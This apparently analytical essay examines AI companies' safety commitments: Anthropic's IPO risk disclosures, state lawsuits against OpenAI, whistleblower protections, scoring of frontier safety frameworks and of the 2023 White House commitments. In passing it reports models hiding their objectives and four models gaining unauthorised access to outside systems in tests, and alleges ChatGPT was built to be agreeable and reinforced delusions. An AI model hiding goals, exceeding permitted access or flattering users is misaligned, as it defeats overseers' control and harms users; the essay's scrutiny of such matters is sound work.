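Vague assurances become riskier when a company supports them with facts. Massey Energy, a coal company, repeatedly told investors that safety came first and cited its low injury rates. After an explosion killed 29 of its miners in 2010, a federal judge refused to dismiss the shareholders' suit, and the case settled for $265 million. Adding "we believe" does not always protect a company, because the Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that an opinion in an offering document can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about how it reached that opinion.

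These rules give a rough idea of how a court might treat some of Anthropic's sentences:

| What Anthropic wrote | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| It is "a deeply values-driven organization" (founders' letter to investors) | Puffery |
| It "would strongly consider pausing" (RSP) | Close to puffery, unless its leaders had already ruled a pause out |
| Its models may improve faster than its safety measures (offering document) | A warning, but misleading if this had already happened and Anthropic hid it |
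| It "delayed the pretraining of our next model by at least six weeks" (Amodei's essay) | A fact, so investors could sue if it were false and they lost money because of it |

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic made its offering document public on 26 October 2026. In November it sold 980 million shares at $83 each, worth about $81 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page document, compared with 38 of more than 250 pages in SpaceX's.

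*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's unusual warnings that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that the company may become less able to measure how well its models are aligned because they are getting better at hiding their objectives. Anthropic also warned that insurers might not have enough capacity to cover a catastrophe. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) notes its disclosure that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. After the Alphabet case, describing those incidents as only a possibility would have been legally dangerous.

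These warnings are poor evidence of how much Anthropic cares about safety. A company protects itself by listing every danger it can think of, so a careless company with good lawyers would publish similar warnings. Because promises in an offering document only add to the company's liability, the absence of a promise there is also poor evidence of what the company intends.

Anthropic told investors that its models might develop so fast that it could not put adequate safety measures in place. In its 2023 RSP, it had promised to pause in that situation. The passage Ortutay quotes lists safety incidents, intervention by regulators and damage to Anthropic's reputation as possible consequences, but does not mention pausing.

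Nolan called the risk disclosures in Anthropic's prospectus perhaps the wildest ever from a company trying to go public. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic had mentioned existential risk only briefly and had played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. They differed because the language is extreme for a prospectus but mild for a company whose chief executive has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the filing covers the risks to investors at length and the risks to everyone else hardly at all. The form largely requires this, and Chakravorti wants a second kind of prospectus written for the public.

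Mowshowitz also concluded that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. A month later, on 30 November, eleven days after trading began, Amodei announced the training delay, although no other company had agreed to match it. Mowshowitz's other conclusion was that Anthropic's core plan was recursive self-improvement, without which it expected to lose to its rivals. This is hard to reconcile with essays that present recursive self-improvement mainly as a danger to control.

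If the shares had fallen that day, investors would have asked whether Anthropic had already decided on the delay when it sold the shares. The shares rose, so there was probably no loss to sue over. But a listed company still has a new reason to be careful about promising to pause, because investors may be entitled to know about any private plan to do so.

The prospectus also matters to anyone who relies on the RSP, because the board can rewrite that policy. Anthropic tells investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that its structure is "consistent with our commitment" to safety. That phrase names no action, so it is not a commitment in the sense used here. The governance arrangements are more specific. The Long-Term Benefit Trust generally chooses a majority of the directors, while the founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on other matters put to shareholders. In Mowshowitz's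 reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

OpenAI has no public offering document to compare. It had filed one confidentially by mid-2026, according to PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), but has since put off selling shares.

### The states' suits over ChatGPT

ChatGPT users rarely read safety frameworks or offering documents. They rely on the general impression that the product is safe, and state consumer protection laws cover that kind of impression. In many states, officials need to show only that a company's claims were likely to mislead ordinary people, not that anyone meant to deceive them.

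On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). All but Arizona's are Republicans. They allege that OpenAI built ChatGPT to be agreeable so that people would trust it, and that ChatGPT then reinforced users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan attacks. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said, "OpenAI is hurting kids and they are lying to Iowans." She accuses the company of claiming ChatGPT is safe when it isn't. The headline of Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) shows that the complaints extend beyond children's safety.

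OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading" protections for young people, including parental controls and break reminders, and that "no system can be perfect". In August it had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. It added that it wanted rules for the whole industry, "not just one company".

The suits are at an early stage, and no court appears to have ruled on the allegations. Florida had already sued in June and British Columbia in September, and dozens of private cases were under way. The states can point to a recent success. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Meta had agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety.

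OpenAI will probably argue that a general claim of safety is puffery. That argument weakens if OpenAI also gave users specific reassurances, or if its own records showed harms that it did not mention, as with Massey's injury rates. Safety also means different things to different readers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework deals with harms on the scale of thousands of deaths. The company could comply with it fully and still sell a chatbot that encourages a teenager to kill himself, so compliance would not rebut Iowa's claims.

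### What staff can see and say

Employees know whether a training run has stopped, whether monitoring still uses as much computing power as the company claims, and what managers say about a policy before they change it. At Anthropic, for example, staff could read discussions about dropping the pause promise a year before the public heard of it.

Staff have several reasons to keep quiet. They owe their employer confidentiality, and most American employers can dismiss them for almost any reason the law does not forbid. Many also hold shares worth far more than their salary. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI abandoned the practice, and Altman apologised.

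Legal protection for whistleblowers depends on which text the company has broken. SB 53 protects employees who work on catastrophic risk if they report a serious danger, or a breach of the law, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or the right people inside the company. Breaking the FCF is a breach of the law, but breaking the RSP alone is not. Anthropic partly fills this gap by promising staff an anonymous channel for reporting RSP violations. Federal rules protect reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and informants can receive 10 to 30 percent of a large penalty. An Anthropic engineer who knows of a broken promise therefore has stronger legal protection if the company also made a false statement about it to investors.

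SB 53's list does not include journalists or independent evaluators, so an employee who tells METR something the company wanted to keep private may have no protection under the law. This issue was central to a dispute at OpenAI.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no details of what they had shared.

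The researchers believe OpenAI put its own interests before safety. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to preserve people's ability to monitor AI. The researchers wrote in their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

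Headlines tended to follow one account or the other. The Associated Press headline included the words "in dispute over AI risks", while CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* gave the company's reason.

Both accounts could be largely true. Someone can break a rule on confidential information while doing safety work, and a company can enforce that rule more strictly when the information is embarrassing. It would help to know what the researchers sent, what the written policy allowed, and whether OpenAI has dismissed people in other departments for similar lapses. METR was a recipient, so it knows part of what they sent. OpenAI could publish the policy without revealing any secrets. Until one of them discloses more, the dismissals are weak evidence that OpenAI punishes dissent, though they may still frighten remaining staff.

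That fear would matter to outsiders, who often treat the absence of a whistleblower as a sign that nothing is wrong. Suppose there is an even chance that a company has broken a promise, and 20 employees would know if it had. If each has a 10 percent chance of speaking out, the chance that all 20 stay silent about a real breach is about 12 percent (0.9^20). Silence then lowers the chance of a breach from 50 percent to about 11 percent. If dismissals reduce each employee's chance of speaking out to 2 percent, all 20 stay silent about a real breach 67 percent of the time, and silence lowers the chance of a breach only to 40 percent. Real employees influence each other, so the exact figures mean little. But whatever the reason for the dismissals, if OpenAI's staff now think that talking to evaluators could get them fired, their silence about its next promise is weaker evidence that the company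 has kept it than it would have been in September.

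## Twelve safety frameworks: measuring how strongly the wording commits

Anyone can grade the wording of a company's promise, though outsiders usually need an insider's help to learn whether the company kept it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one after pledging to at the Seoul summit. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses, scored lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

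### How the researchers scored the frameworks

The researchers belong to SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk. They adapted 65 criteria from how industries such as nuclear power and aviation handle danger, and grouped them into four equally weighted dimensions. Identification covers which dangers a company looks for, and analysis covers how much danger it will accept and how it measures that danger. Treatment covers safeguards and monitoring, and governance covers who decides and who checks.

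A company gets 0 percent on a criterion if its framework never mentions the subject, 50 percent if it covers the subject but leaves important gaps, and 100 percent if its treatment is exemplary. The other possible scores are 10, 25, 75 and 90. "We may consider" earns less than "we will". One researcher scored the first three dimensions, another scored governance, and two more checked all the scores for consistency. The researchers published the quotation and the reasoning behind each of the 780 scores.

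| | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Analysis | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 (United Arab Emirates) | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 11% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
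| Median of all twelve | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |
| Best score on every criterion | 51% | 75% | 54% | 28% | 47% |

The last row describes an imaginary company that copied the best passage from the twelve frameworks for each criterion. It would score almost three times the median, so an impossibly high standard doesn't fully explain the low scores. Its scores are much higher for governance than for analysis. Banks and power companies have had risk officers and auditors for decades, and an AI company could adopt the same roles now, but nobody has a settled method for measuring how close a model is to causing a catastrophe.

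The wording is vaguest where readers would most want precision. No company states what probability of a disaster it would accept, although OpenAI does give figures for the size of a severe harm. None sets a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as blocking 99 percent of attempts to trick a model into helping with a weapon. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6 percent.

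Companies write more precisely about securing their computers, where established standards exist. Amazon fills nearly three pages with security measures and names the encryption it uses. Most of the twelve also describe reasonably well how they decide whether to release a model, though they are clearer about who makes the decision than about what would lead that person to refuse.

Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks work better as tools for a company's own learning than as a way for outsiders to hold it to account. That seems fair, and it needn't be a criticism, since a company still working out how to manage a new kind of risk has good reason to write "may" in places. But California and the European Union now rely on these documents for accountability.

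### What the scores miss

The researchers graded what companies wrote, not what they did. They point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card despite having committed to sharing its test results. They also checked whether a framework contains a process, not whether the process is any good, so a company could score well for a clear threshold set far too high.

Companies also find it easier to make promises they are unlikely to have to keep. For 24 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the five that the researchers considered to be at the frontier. One of those companies is G42, which came third overall with a framework that SaferAI helped to write, so SaferAI was partly grading its own work. The researchers disclose this, and their published reasoning lets readers check for favouritism.

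One of the 65 criteria is whether a company will halt development when its safeguards fall short. It counts for 20 percent of a group that is 65 percent of one dimension, and that dimension is 25 percent of the total, so the criterion is worth about 3.3 percent overall. The researchers gave the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which still contained the promise to pause, 50 percent on this criterion. The most argued-over promise in the field therefore contributed about 1.6 points to Anthropic's 34. With a zero on this criterion and the same scores elsewhere, Anthropic would have fallen just behind OpenAI.

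The ranking also depends on which evidence is counted. Meta narrowly beat Google DeepMind here because its framework explains in more detail how a model could cause each disaster, while Google's relies more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". AI Lab Watch, which also counts research and published test results, gave Google 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. Its result is probably more useful for choosing an employer, and this one for judging what a regulator could enforce.

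### What has changed since

xAI and Google changed their frameworks while the researchers were still working, and both lost marks. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" throughout a passage on sharing information. It had undertaken to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain emergencies, and now wrote that it "may" do so. Google had named three internal councils that oversee its framework, and replaced them with an "appropriate governance function". It had also illustrated one threshold, a substantial acceleration of AI research, with a doubling of the usual pace, and it took the figure out.

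Neither company explained these changes, so the researchers could not tell whether either had learned something or was lowering its standards. They contrast this with Anthropic, which published long explanations when it dropped its pause promise.

The scores are now out of date for most of the best-known companies. Anthropic has moved from version 2.2 to 3.4, Google from 3.0 to 3.1, and xAI has rewritten its framework. OpenAI has added a separate document for its legal duties but still treats the scored framework as the foundation.

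If Anthropic were scored again, it could lose points on one criterion and gain some on another. It had earned 100 percent for a testing schedule based on both time and computing power, which version 3.4 replaces with a report every three to six months and extra analyses for much more capable models. All twelve companies scored zero on whether outside evaluators can publish their findings without interference. Anthropic now says that when it commissions a full review of a Risk Report, the reviewers may publish anything except confidential information. This is a real concession, though the review is compulsory only in some circumstances and the change would add at most a fifth of a point to Anthropic's total.

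None of the companies appears to have responded publicly to the scores. The closest thing to a reply is Karnofsky's general argument against rigid commitments. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he concedes that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". Stelling and colleagues cite his argument and accept that it may be right for a document meant for internal learning.

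Other researchers have mostly responded to the frameworks themselves. Stein-Perlman complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the 2025 version, which came second of the twelve, "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI does not specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

A single percentage combines several ways a promise can be strong. In *The Concept of Legalization* (2000), Kenneth Abbott, Robert Keohane and colleagues separated them by grading agreements between governments on three scales. Obligation is how far the parties are legally bound, from an unconditional duty to an explicit statement that nothing is binding. Precision is how clearly the rules define the conduct they require. Delegation is how much authority the parties give to someone else to interpret the rules, settle disputes or make further rules.

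An agreement can score high on one scale and low on another. The arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union were binding and precise, but no court could rule on a breach. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a declaration on security and human rights signed by 35 states, set out its principles in detail but was deliberately not a treaty.

Anthropic's RSP resembles the Helsinki document because it is voluntary but precise in places. Delegation is low, because an Anthropic employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, makes the "judgment calls on policy interpretation". When it is unclear whether OpenAI's framework covers a model, the company's internal Safety Advisory Group decides. California's SB 53 raised the obligation behind the frameworks it covers without changing their wording, and gave the Attorney General a role in enforcing them. A reader who has only the text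 can therefore judge precision fairly well, but has to look up the law to judge obligation and delegation.

Anthropic favours much more delegation for the industry as a whole. It writes that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough, but it does not commit to that arrangement in the meantime.

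Martha Finnemore and Stephen Toope objected in 2001 that the three scales describe only the formal side of law. People also follow rules because they consider them legitimate or are used to them, which may be why Anthropic has met some goals it was free to miss.

### A coding sheet for single clauses

A reader can take one sentence and ask eight questions about it, giving two points for a firm answer, none for an empty one, and one for anything in between. Grading a whole document doesn't show which sentences make the commitments.

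| Field | Two points | No points |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | A named company, body or person | Nobody in particular |
| How strong is the verb? | "Must", "will" | "May", "consider" |
| What is the trigger? | A stated condition, or the duty always applies | None given |
| What is the threshold for doing enough? | A number or list that others can check | No standard |
| What is the deadline? | A date, an interval or an event | None |
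| What are the exceptions? | None | The author's own choice |
| Who judges? | An outsider | The author |
| What does the author publish? | The full result | Nothing |

The verb and the exceptions correspond roughly to obligation. The actor, trigger, threshold and deadline correspond to precision, and the judge to delegation. Publication also falls under delegation, because outsiders can't judge unpublished material.

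OpenAI's wording is firm when it writes that systems with High capability "must have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the associated risk" before deployment, and hedged when it writes that its Safety Advisory Group "may opt to get independent expert opinion". Anthropic's wording is firm when it writes, "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months", and hedged when it writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases its policy does not cover. On this first pass, the coder uses definitions from the rest of each document but counts only the exceptions stated in the sentence itself.

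| | OpenAI: safeguards | Anthropic: Risk Report | OpenAI: expert opinion | Anthropic: pausing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | OpenAI, by implication (1) | Anthropic (2) | Safety Advisory Group (2) | Anthropic (2) |
| Verb | "must" (2) | "will" (2) | "may opt to" (0) | "would strongly consider" (0) |
| Trigger | Model reaches High (2) | Always applies (2) | None (0) | None (0) |
| Threshold | "sufficiently minimize" (1) | List of required contents (2) | None (0) | None (0) |
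| Deadline | Before deployment (2) | Every three to six months (2) | None (0) | None (0) |
| Exceptions | None in the sentence (2) | None in the sentence (2) | No duty to except (0) | No duty to except (0) |
| Who judges | OpenAI's leaders (0) | Anyone with a calendar (2) | Safety Advisory Group (0) | Anthropic (0) |
| Publication | Information about safeguards, possibly summarised (1) | The report, with redactions (1) | Nothing (0) | Nothing (0) |
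| Total out of 16 | 11 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

The two firm sentences are clearly stronger than the two hedged ones, but the order within the firm pair is awkward because Anthropic's promise to publish a report scores highest, and publishing a report does not by itself stop a dangerous model from reaching the public. OpenAI's sentence directly addresses keeping such a model from the public, but it scores lower because no one has defined "sufficiently" numerically. A high score means that a breach would be easy to prove, so a company could raise its average by adding many small, exact promises and leaving the large one vague.

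### What one exception does to a score

The escape clause about reckless rivals in the same framework changes how the safeguards sentence reads. Before OpenAI lowers its safeguards under that clause, it must "rigorously confirm" that a rival has released a comparably dangerous system with weaker safeguards, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to prove that they are.

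On the coding sheet this is a conditional exception, so the mark falls from two to one and the total from 11 to 10. It is better to record the exception next to the score than to include it in the total. Taking off one point is surely too little, because the exception changes what "must" requires while it applies. A coder could instead take the score from the other seven fields and multiply it by 1 if there is no exception, by a half if there is a conditional one and by 0 if the author can abandon the commitment at will. OpenAI's sentence would then drop from 9 out of 14 to 4.5. But Anthropic's board can amend any part of the RSP, so every sentence in it would score zero, including the Risk Report promise that Anthropic has kept.

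Exceptions of this kind are common. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, found that at least six of thirteen published frameworks compared a model's risk with that of rivals' models. The thirteenth framework came from Shanghai AI Lab. OpenAI's clause was the most demanding of the six, and Anthropic's at the time set no minimum level of protection.

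Meta builds the comparison with rivals into its definition of the threshold, so a coder who looked only for exceptions would miss it. Meta counts a model as critical only if a particular disaster would not happen without it. If a rival's model could cause the same disaster, Meta's would not cross the threshold, and Meta would need no exception. Microsoft and Amazon do something similar when they measure what a model adds to the tools people already have.

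Williams and colleagues accept that the idea is reasonable, since a company gains little by guarding against a danger that already exists elsewhere. But they object that a company can rarely know this is the case. It would have to establish that the rival's model is as capable as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that copying them would add no risk. In May 2025, Anthropic found it hard to tell whether one of its own models had crossed a threshold, and it knows far less about other companies' models.

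Copying a rival adds no risk of misuse only if criminals already know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it and would gain nothing from using both. Other dangers grow with use. If poor medical advice from a chatbot harms a certain share of its users, a second careless chatbot harms more people. If each of two models has a 1 percent chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one does is nearly 2 percent.

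Small increases in risk also compound. If each company treats a 5 percent increase in the total risk as negligible, ten such decisions raise it by about 63 percent (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), even though no company has done anything it considers significant.

Such a clause barely affects a score for a whole document. Stelling and colleagues gave Google a lower score for its definition of acceptable risk because it allows comparisons with competitors. But that criterion makes up only about 2.3 percent of the total, so dropping from 25 to 10 percent on it would lower Google's overall score by about a third of a percentage point.

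In the 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, a careless competitor could release the company from a duty, which is an exception. In version 3.4, Anthropic must delay if every competitor at the frontier can show that it has contained the risk, which is a trigger. A coder would record fewer exceptions in the new text and might score it higher, although the duty to delay now arises much less often.

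Version 3.4 also has a clause that, unlike the others, lets competitors' actions raise Anthropic's standard. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic promises a "significant effort" to match it, though it would not necessarily delay a model to do so.

### Do two readers give the same score?

Stelling and colleagues write that the competitor provision in Google's version 3.0 had no counterpart in version 2.0. Williams and colleagues trace it to version 2.0, in which Google wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. The two groups probably disagreed about whether a remark on the whole industry counts as a provision about competitors, a kind of decision that a coder makes hundreds of times.

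Researchers measure this with coder agreement, usually through a statistic that Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, called kappa. Suppose two people label the same 100 sentences as binding or hedged, and they agree on 80. That sounds good, but some of the agreement is luck. If each of them calls half the sentences binding, two people labelling at random would both say "binding" a quarter of the time and both say "hedged" a quarter of the time, so they would agree on 50 percent. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible beyond chance:

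(0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In 1977, Richard Landis and Gary Koch suggested labels that people still use: 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial and anything higher is almost perfect. They admitted that the divisions were arbitrary. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised a related measure, recommends at least 0.80 for firm conclusions and about 0.67 for tentative ones. The agreement between the two coders above is too low by his standard, so they should revise their instructions and repeat the coding.

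The correction for chance matters most when one label is rare, as firm promises are in many frameworks. Suppose each coder now calls only 10 of the 100 sentences binding, and they again agree on 80. By chance alone they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 percent, so kappa is slightly below zero. Reporting only "80 percent agreement" would hide the fact that the coders did not agree on a single binding sentence.

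Stelling and colleagues can't report a kappa because one person scored each criterion first, and the others then reviewed those scores and discussed them until few disagreements remained. This is a sensible way to reach a careful judgement, but it doesn't show how much an independent second team's scores would differ. Small gaps between scores may mean little. For example, OpenAI's governance score is 35 percent in the main text and 39 percent in the appendix. That difference changes its overall score by one point, which is as large as Anthropic's lead over OpenAI. It is safe to say that both companies wrote much stronger frameworks than Cohere, but not that either wrote a stronger one than the other.

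Where coders disagree can also be useful evidence. If they agree on everything except the trigger of one clause, the clause probably has two readings, as OpenAI's rule on misalignment safeguards did. Vagueness is harder to detect this way, because two coders can agree that "sufficiently minimize" deserves one point and still disagree about whether a company has done it.

### Letting software do the reading

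Reading every version of every framework by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate the work. The oldest method is to count words. *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?* (2011) introduced word lists for company reports, including strong words such as "must" and "will" and weak ones such as "may" and "could". Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald built their own lists because almost three-quarters of the words a general dictionary treated as negative were not negative in finance.

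Word lists are easy to apply and anyone can reproduce the count, but they make predictable mistakes. Anthropic's statement that it "will not necessarily delay" contains a strong word but promises nothing. OpenAI writes that it "will work with third parties" to test its safeguards, but only if it deems this warranted and good testers are available. Anthropic's "would strongly consider pausing" gains a point because "strongly" is on the strong-word list. Word lists also miss promises that contain no listed word, such as xAI's old limit on lying, written in the present tense.

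Another method is to train a program on thousands of sentences that people have labelled. Julia Bingler and colleagues trained one on companies' climate reports to separate commitments from other text, and specific commitments from vague ones. In a 2024 paper they found that companies with a larger share of vague commitments tended to have faster growth in emissions. This is a correlation, but it suggests that vague wording can be evidence about conduct. A dozen AI companies are too few for the same test.

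Trained programs often do badly on kinds of text they have not seen. In a 2010 competition to detect hedged sentences, organised by Richárd Farkas and colleagues, the best scores were about 86 on biology papers and about 60 on Wikipedia articles, where 100 means no misses and no false alarms. Safety frameworks are part legal text and part research plan, so a program trained on climate reports would need new training examples.

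Large language models can label text from instructions alone, without training examples. Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues reported in 2023 that ChatGPT labelled tweets and news articles more accurately than paid online workers, by about 25 percentage points on average. It also agreed with itself more often than trained human coders agreed with one another. This consistency is weaker evidence of accuracy than it sounds, because a model that misreads a clause tends to misread it the same way twice.

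In *Automated Annotation with Generative AI Requires Validation* (2023), Nicholas Pangakis and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 27 labelling tasks from published social science. Its median accuracy was 85 percent, but on nine tasks it either missed more than half of the texts it should have found or was wrong about more than half of those it picked out. As with the two coders above, a high accuracy figure can hide failure on a rare label. In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Joachim Baumann and colleagues tested 18 models and found that relying on even the best models' labels led to a wrong conclusion for about one research hypothesis in three. Small changes to the instructions could change the result.

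Today's models are far more capable than those and would rarely misread "will not necessarily". Their output still needs checking, because the hard cases are often hard for people as well. If a clause really has two readings, a model that confidently returns only one omits the most useful fact about the clause, which is that it's ambiguous. A coder can ask the model to give every reading it finds plausible and quote the words that support each one.

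The best general models also come from companies whose frameworks are on the list. A reader who asks Claude to grade Anthropic, or ChatGPT to grade OpenAI, can't easily rule out bias. Using models from several companies and hiding the company's name both help, though a model may still recognise a well-known framework. The usual safeguard is to have two people code a sample of clauses by hand, then compare their kappa with the model's kappa against each of them. If the model agrees with each person about as well as they agree with each other, it can reasonably code the rest, including each new version on the day it comes out.

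## The White House commitments of 2023 and 2026: scoring promises against conduct

A coding sheet grades only what a company wrote. Checking whether the company did it requires a second set of evidence, which nobody has collected for most safety frameworks. The most thorough attempt at such a check covers a shorter and older text, the eight voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the Biden White House in 2023.

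Seven companies signed the White House commitments in July 2023: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Inflection. Eight more followed in September, including Nvidia and Cohere, and Apple joined in July 2024. O'Brien and Miller reported at the time that some commitments called for outside oversight but did not explain who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force.

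The scope changed between the first two rounds. The July commitments covered models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Taken literally, this wording exempted any company whose models always trailed the leader's. In September the White House changed the comparison to the signing company's own most advanced model, so a trailing company's new models could be covered too.

### Turning promises into questions

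Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories. The commitments don't define what counts as doing enough, so the researchers turned phrases from the text into 30 yes-or-no questions. In the seventh commitment, for example, the companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", advancing safety research and privacy, and protecting children. That became four questions. To get the point for teams, a company had to identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks, which only Google and Inflection did.

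The researchers accepted only what a company had published about itself by the end of 2024. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis so that each company controlled its own score. Two of them independently scored all 480 combinations of company and question, giving a source and a quotation for each, and the whole group settled disagreements.

The two scorers agreed on 75.6 percent of the answers, which the researchers call substantial. If each scorer answered yes about 53 percent of the time, the rate in the final scores, they would have agreed on about half the answers by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would then be roughly 0.51, which is moderate on the usual scale and too low by Krippendorff's standard. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the ambiguous wording of the commitments.

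| Commitment | What the companies promised, in short | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Attack their own models, with outside experts, to find dangers | 3 | 35% |
| Information sharing | Work towards sharing what they learn about risks with each other and with governments | 4 | 53% |
| Model weight security | Protect the files that make up an unreleased model from theft | 3 | 17% |
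| Third-party reporting | Reward outsiders who find weaknesses | 2 | 34% |
| Marking AI content | Help people recognise AI-made sound and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | Publish what models can do, their limits and their proper uses | 7 | 64% |
| Research on social risks | Empower safety teams, advance safety research and privacy, protect children | 4 | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | Support work on problems such as cancer, and educate workers and citizens | 3 | 35% |

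OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points, or 83 percent. Anthropic scored 80 percent, Google 77, Microsoft 73, and Amazon and Meta 67 each. Apple came last with 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average was 53 percent. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, which publishes guidance on meeting such commitments. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69 percent and the September group 45.

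The 92 percent for marking AI content is partly an artifact of the scoring method. A company that makes no audio or images got all four points for a promise that didn't apply to it, as many as Apple earned on the whole test. The figure for model weight security is also uncertain, because the paper gives both 17 and 23 percent. The higher figure depends on a table that gives Palantir full marks, but the text lists Palantir among the eleven companies that scored zero.

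The researchers were strict in some places and generous in others. Meta counted its published information about models as information sharing, but the researchers gave points only for sharing information that was not already public. Salesforce lost a point because it did not specify that its bug bounties covered its AI systems. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child protection groups, even though the encryption on its platforms hides child abuse material from detection. The researchers chose to credit any constructive step and ignore contrary behaviour. They also excluded journalism as evidence, so OpenAI could not lose its point for advancing safety research over Fortune's report that its superalignment team never received the computing power it was promised.

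No score can show whether the commitments changed what companies did. Every company got the point for reporting its models' capabilities, but companies do that to sell the models. In 2024, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories about their progress, and six replied. She found evidence of more testing and watermarking, but less evidence of information sharing and public reporting. Her findings are similar to the researchers' and leave the same uncertainty about what the companies would have done without the commitments.

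### What a zero means

The study's main weakness is that a company that keeps a promise privately gets the same score as one that breaks it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish evidence, and some had good reasons not to. For example, a detailed account of how a company protects its model weights could help someone steal them.

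Suppose that 70 of 100 companies limit access to their weights to staff who need it, and that one in five of those 70 publishes the fact. If a company gets a point only for public evidence, 14 companies get the point and 86 get zero, but 56 of those 86 are keeping the promise. A zero therefore lowers the probability that a company limits access only from 70 percent to about 65 percent. But a company that promises public reporting and publishes nothing has broken its promise, so a zero for public reporting is strong evidence if the researchers searched well.

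The low score for security is therefore weak evidence of bad security, while the 64 percent for public reporting is better evidence that companies fell short. The researchers defend their rule on the grounds that each security measure had been disclosed by at least one company, so the others could probably have disclosed something without helping an attacker. That is a good argument for more disclosure, but a company that scored zero may still have taken security measures it didn't disclose.

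They recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show it had been met, suit the particular company, and require public reports, perhaps six months after signing. They also praise Anthropic for a web page that matches each of its commitments with what it has done, whereas several other companies had simply declared that they were fulfilling theirs.

### The accord of September 2026

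The Trump administration obtained its own set of promises, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, on 29 September 2026. President Trump signed it with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. According to reports collected in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), the head of Meta wrote the text, and Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign.

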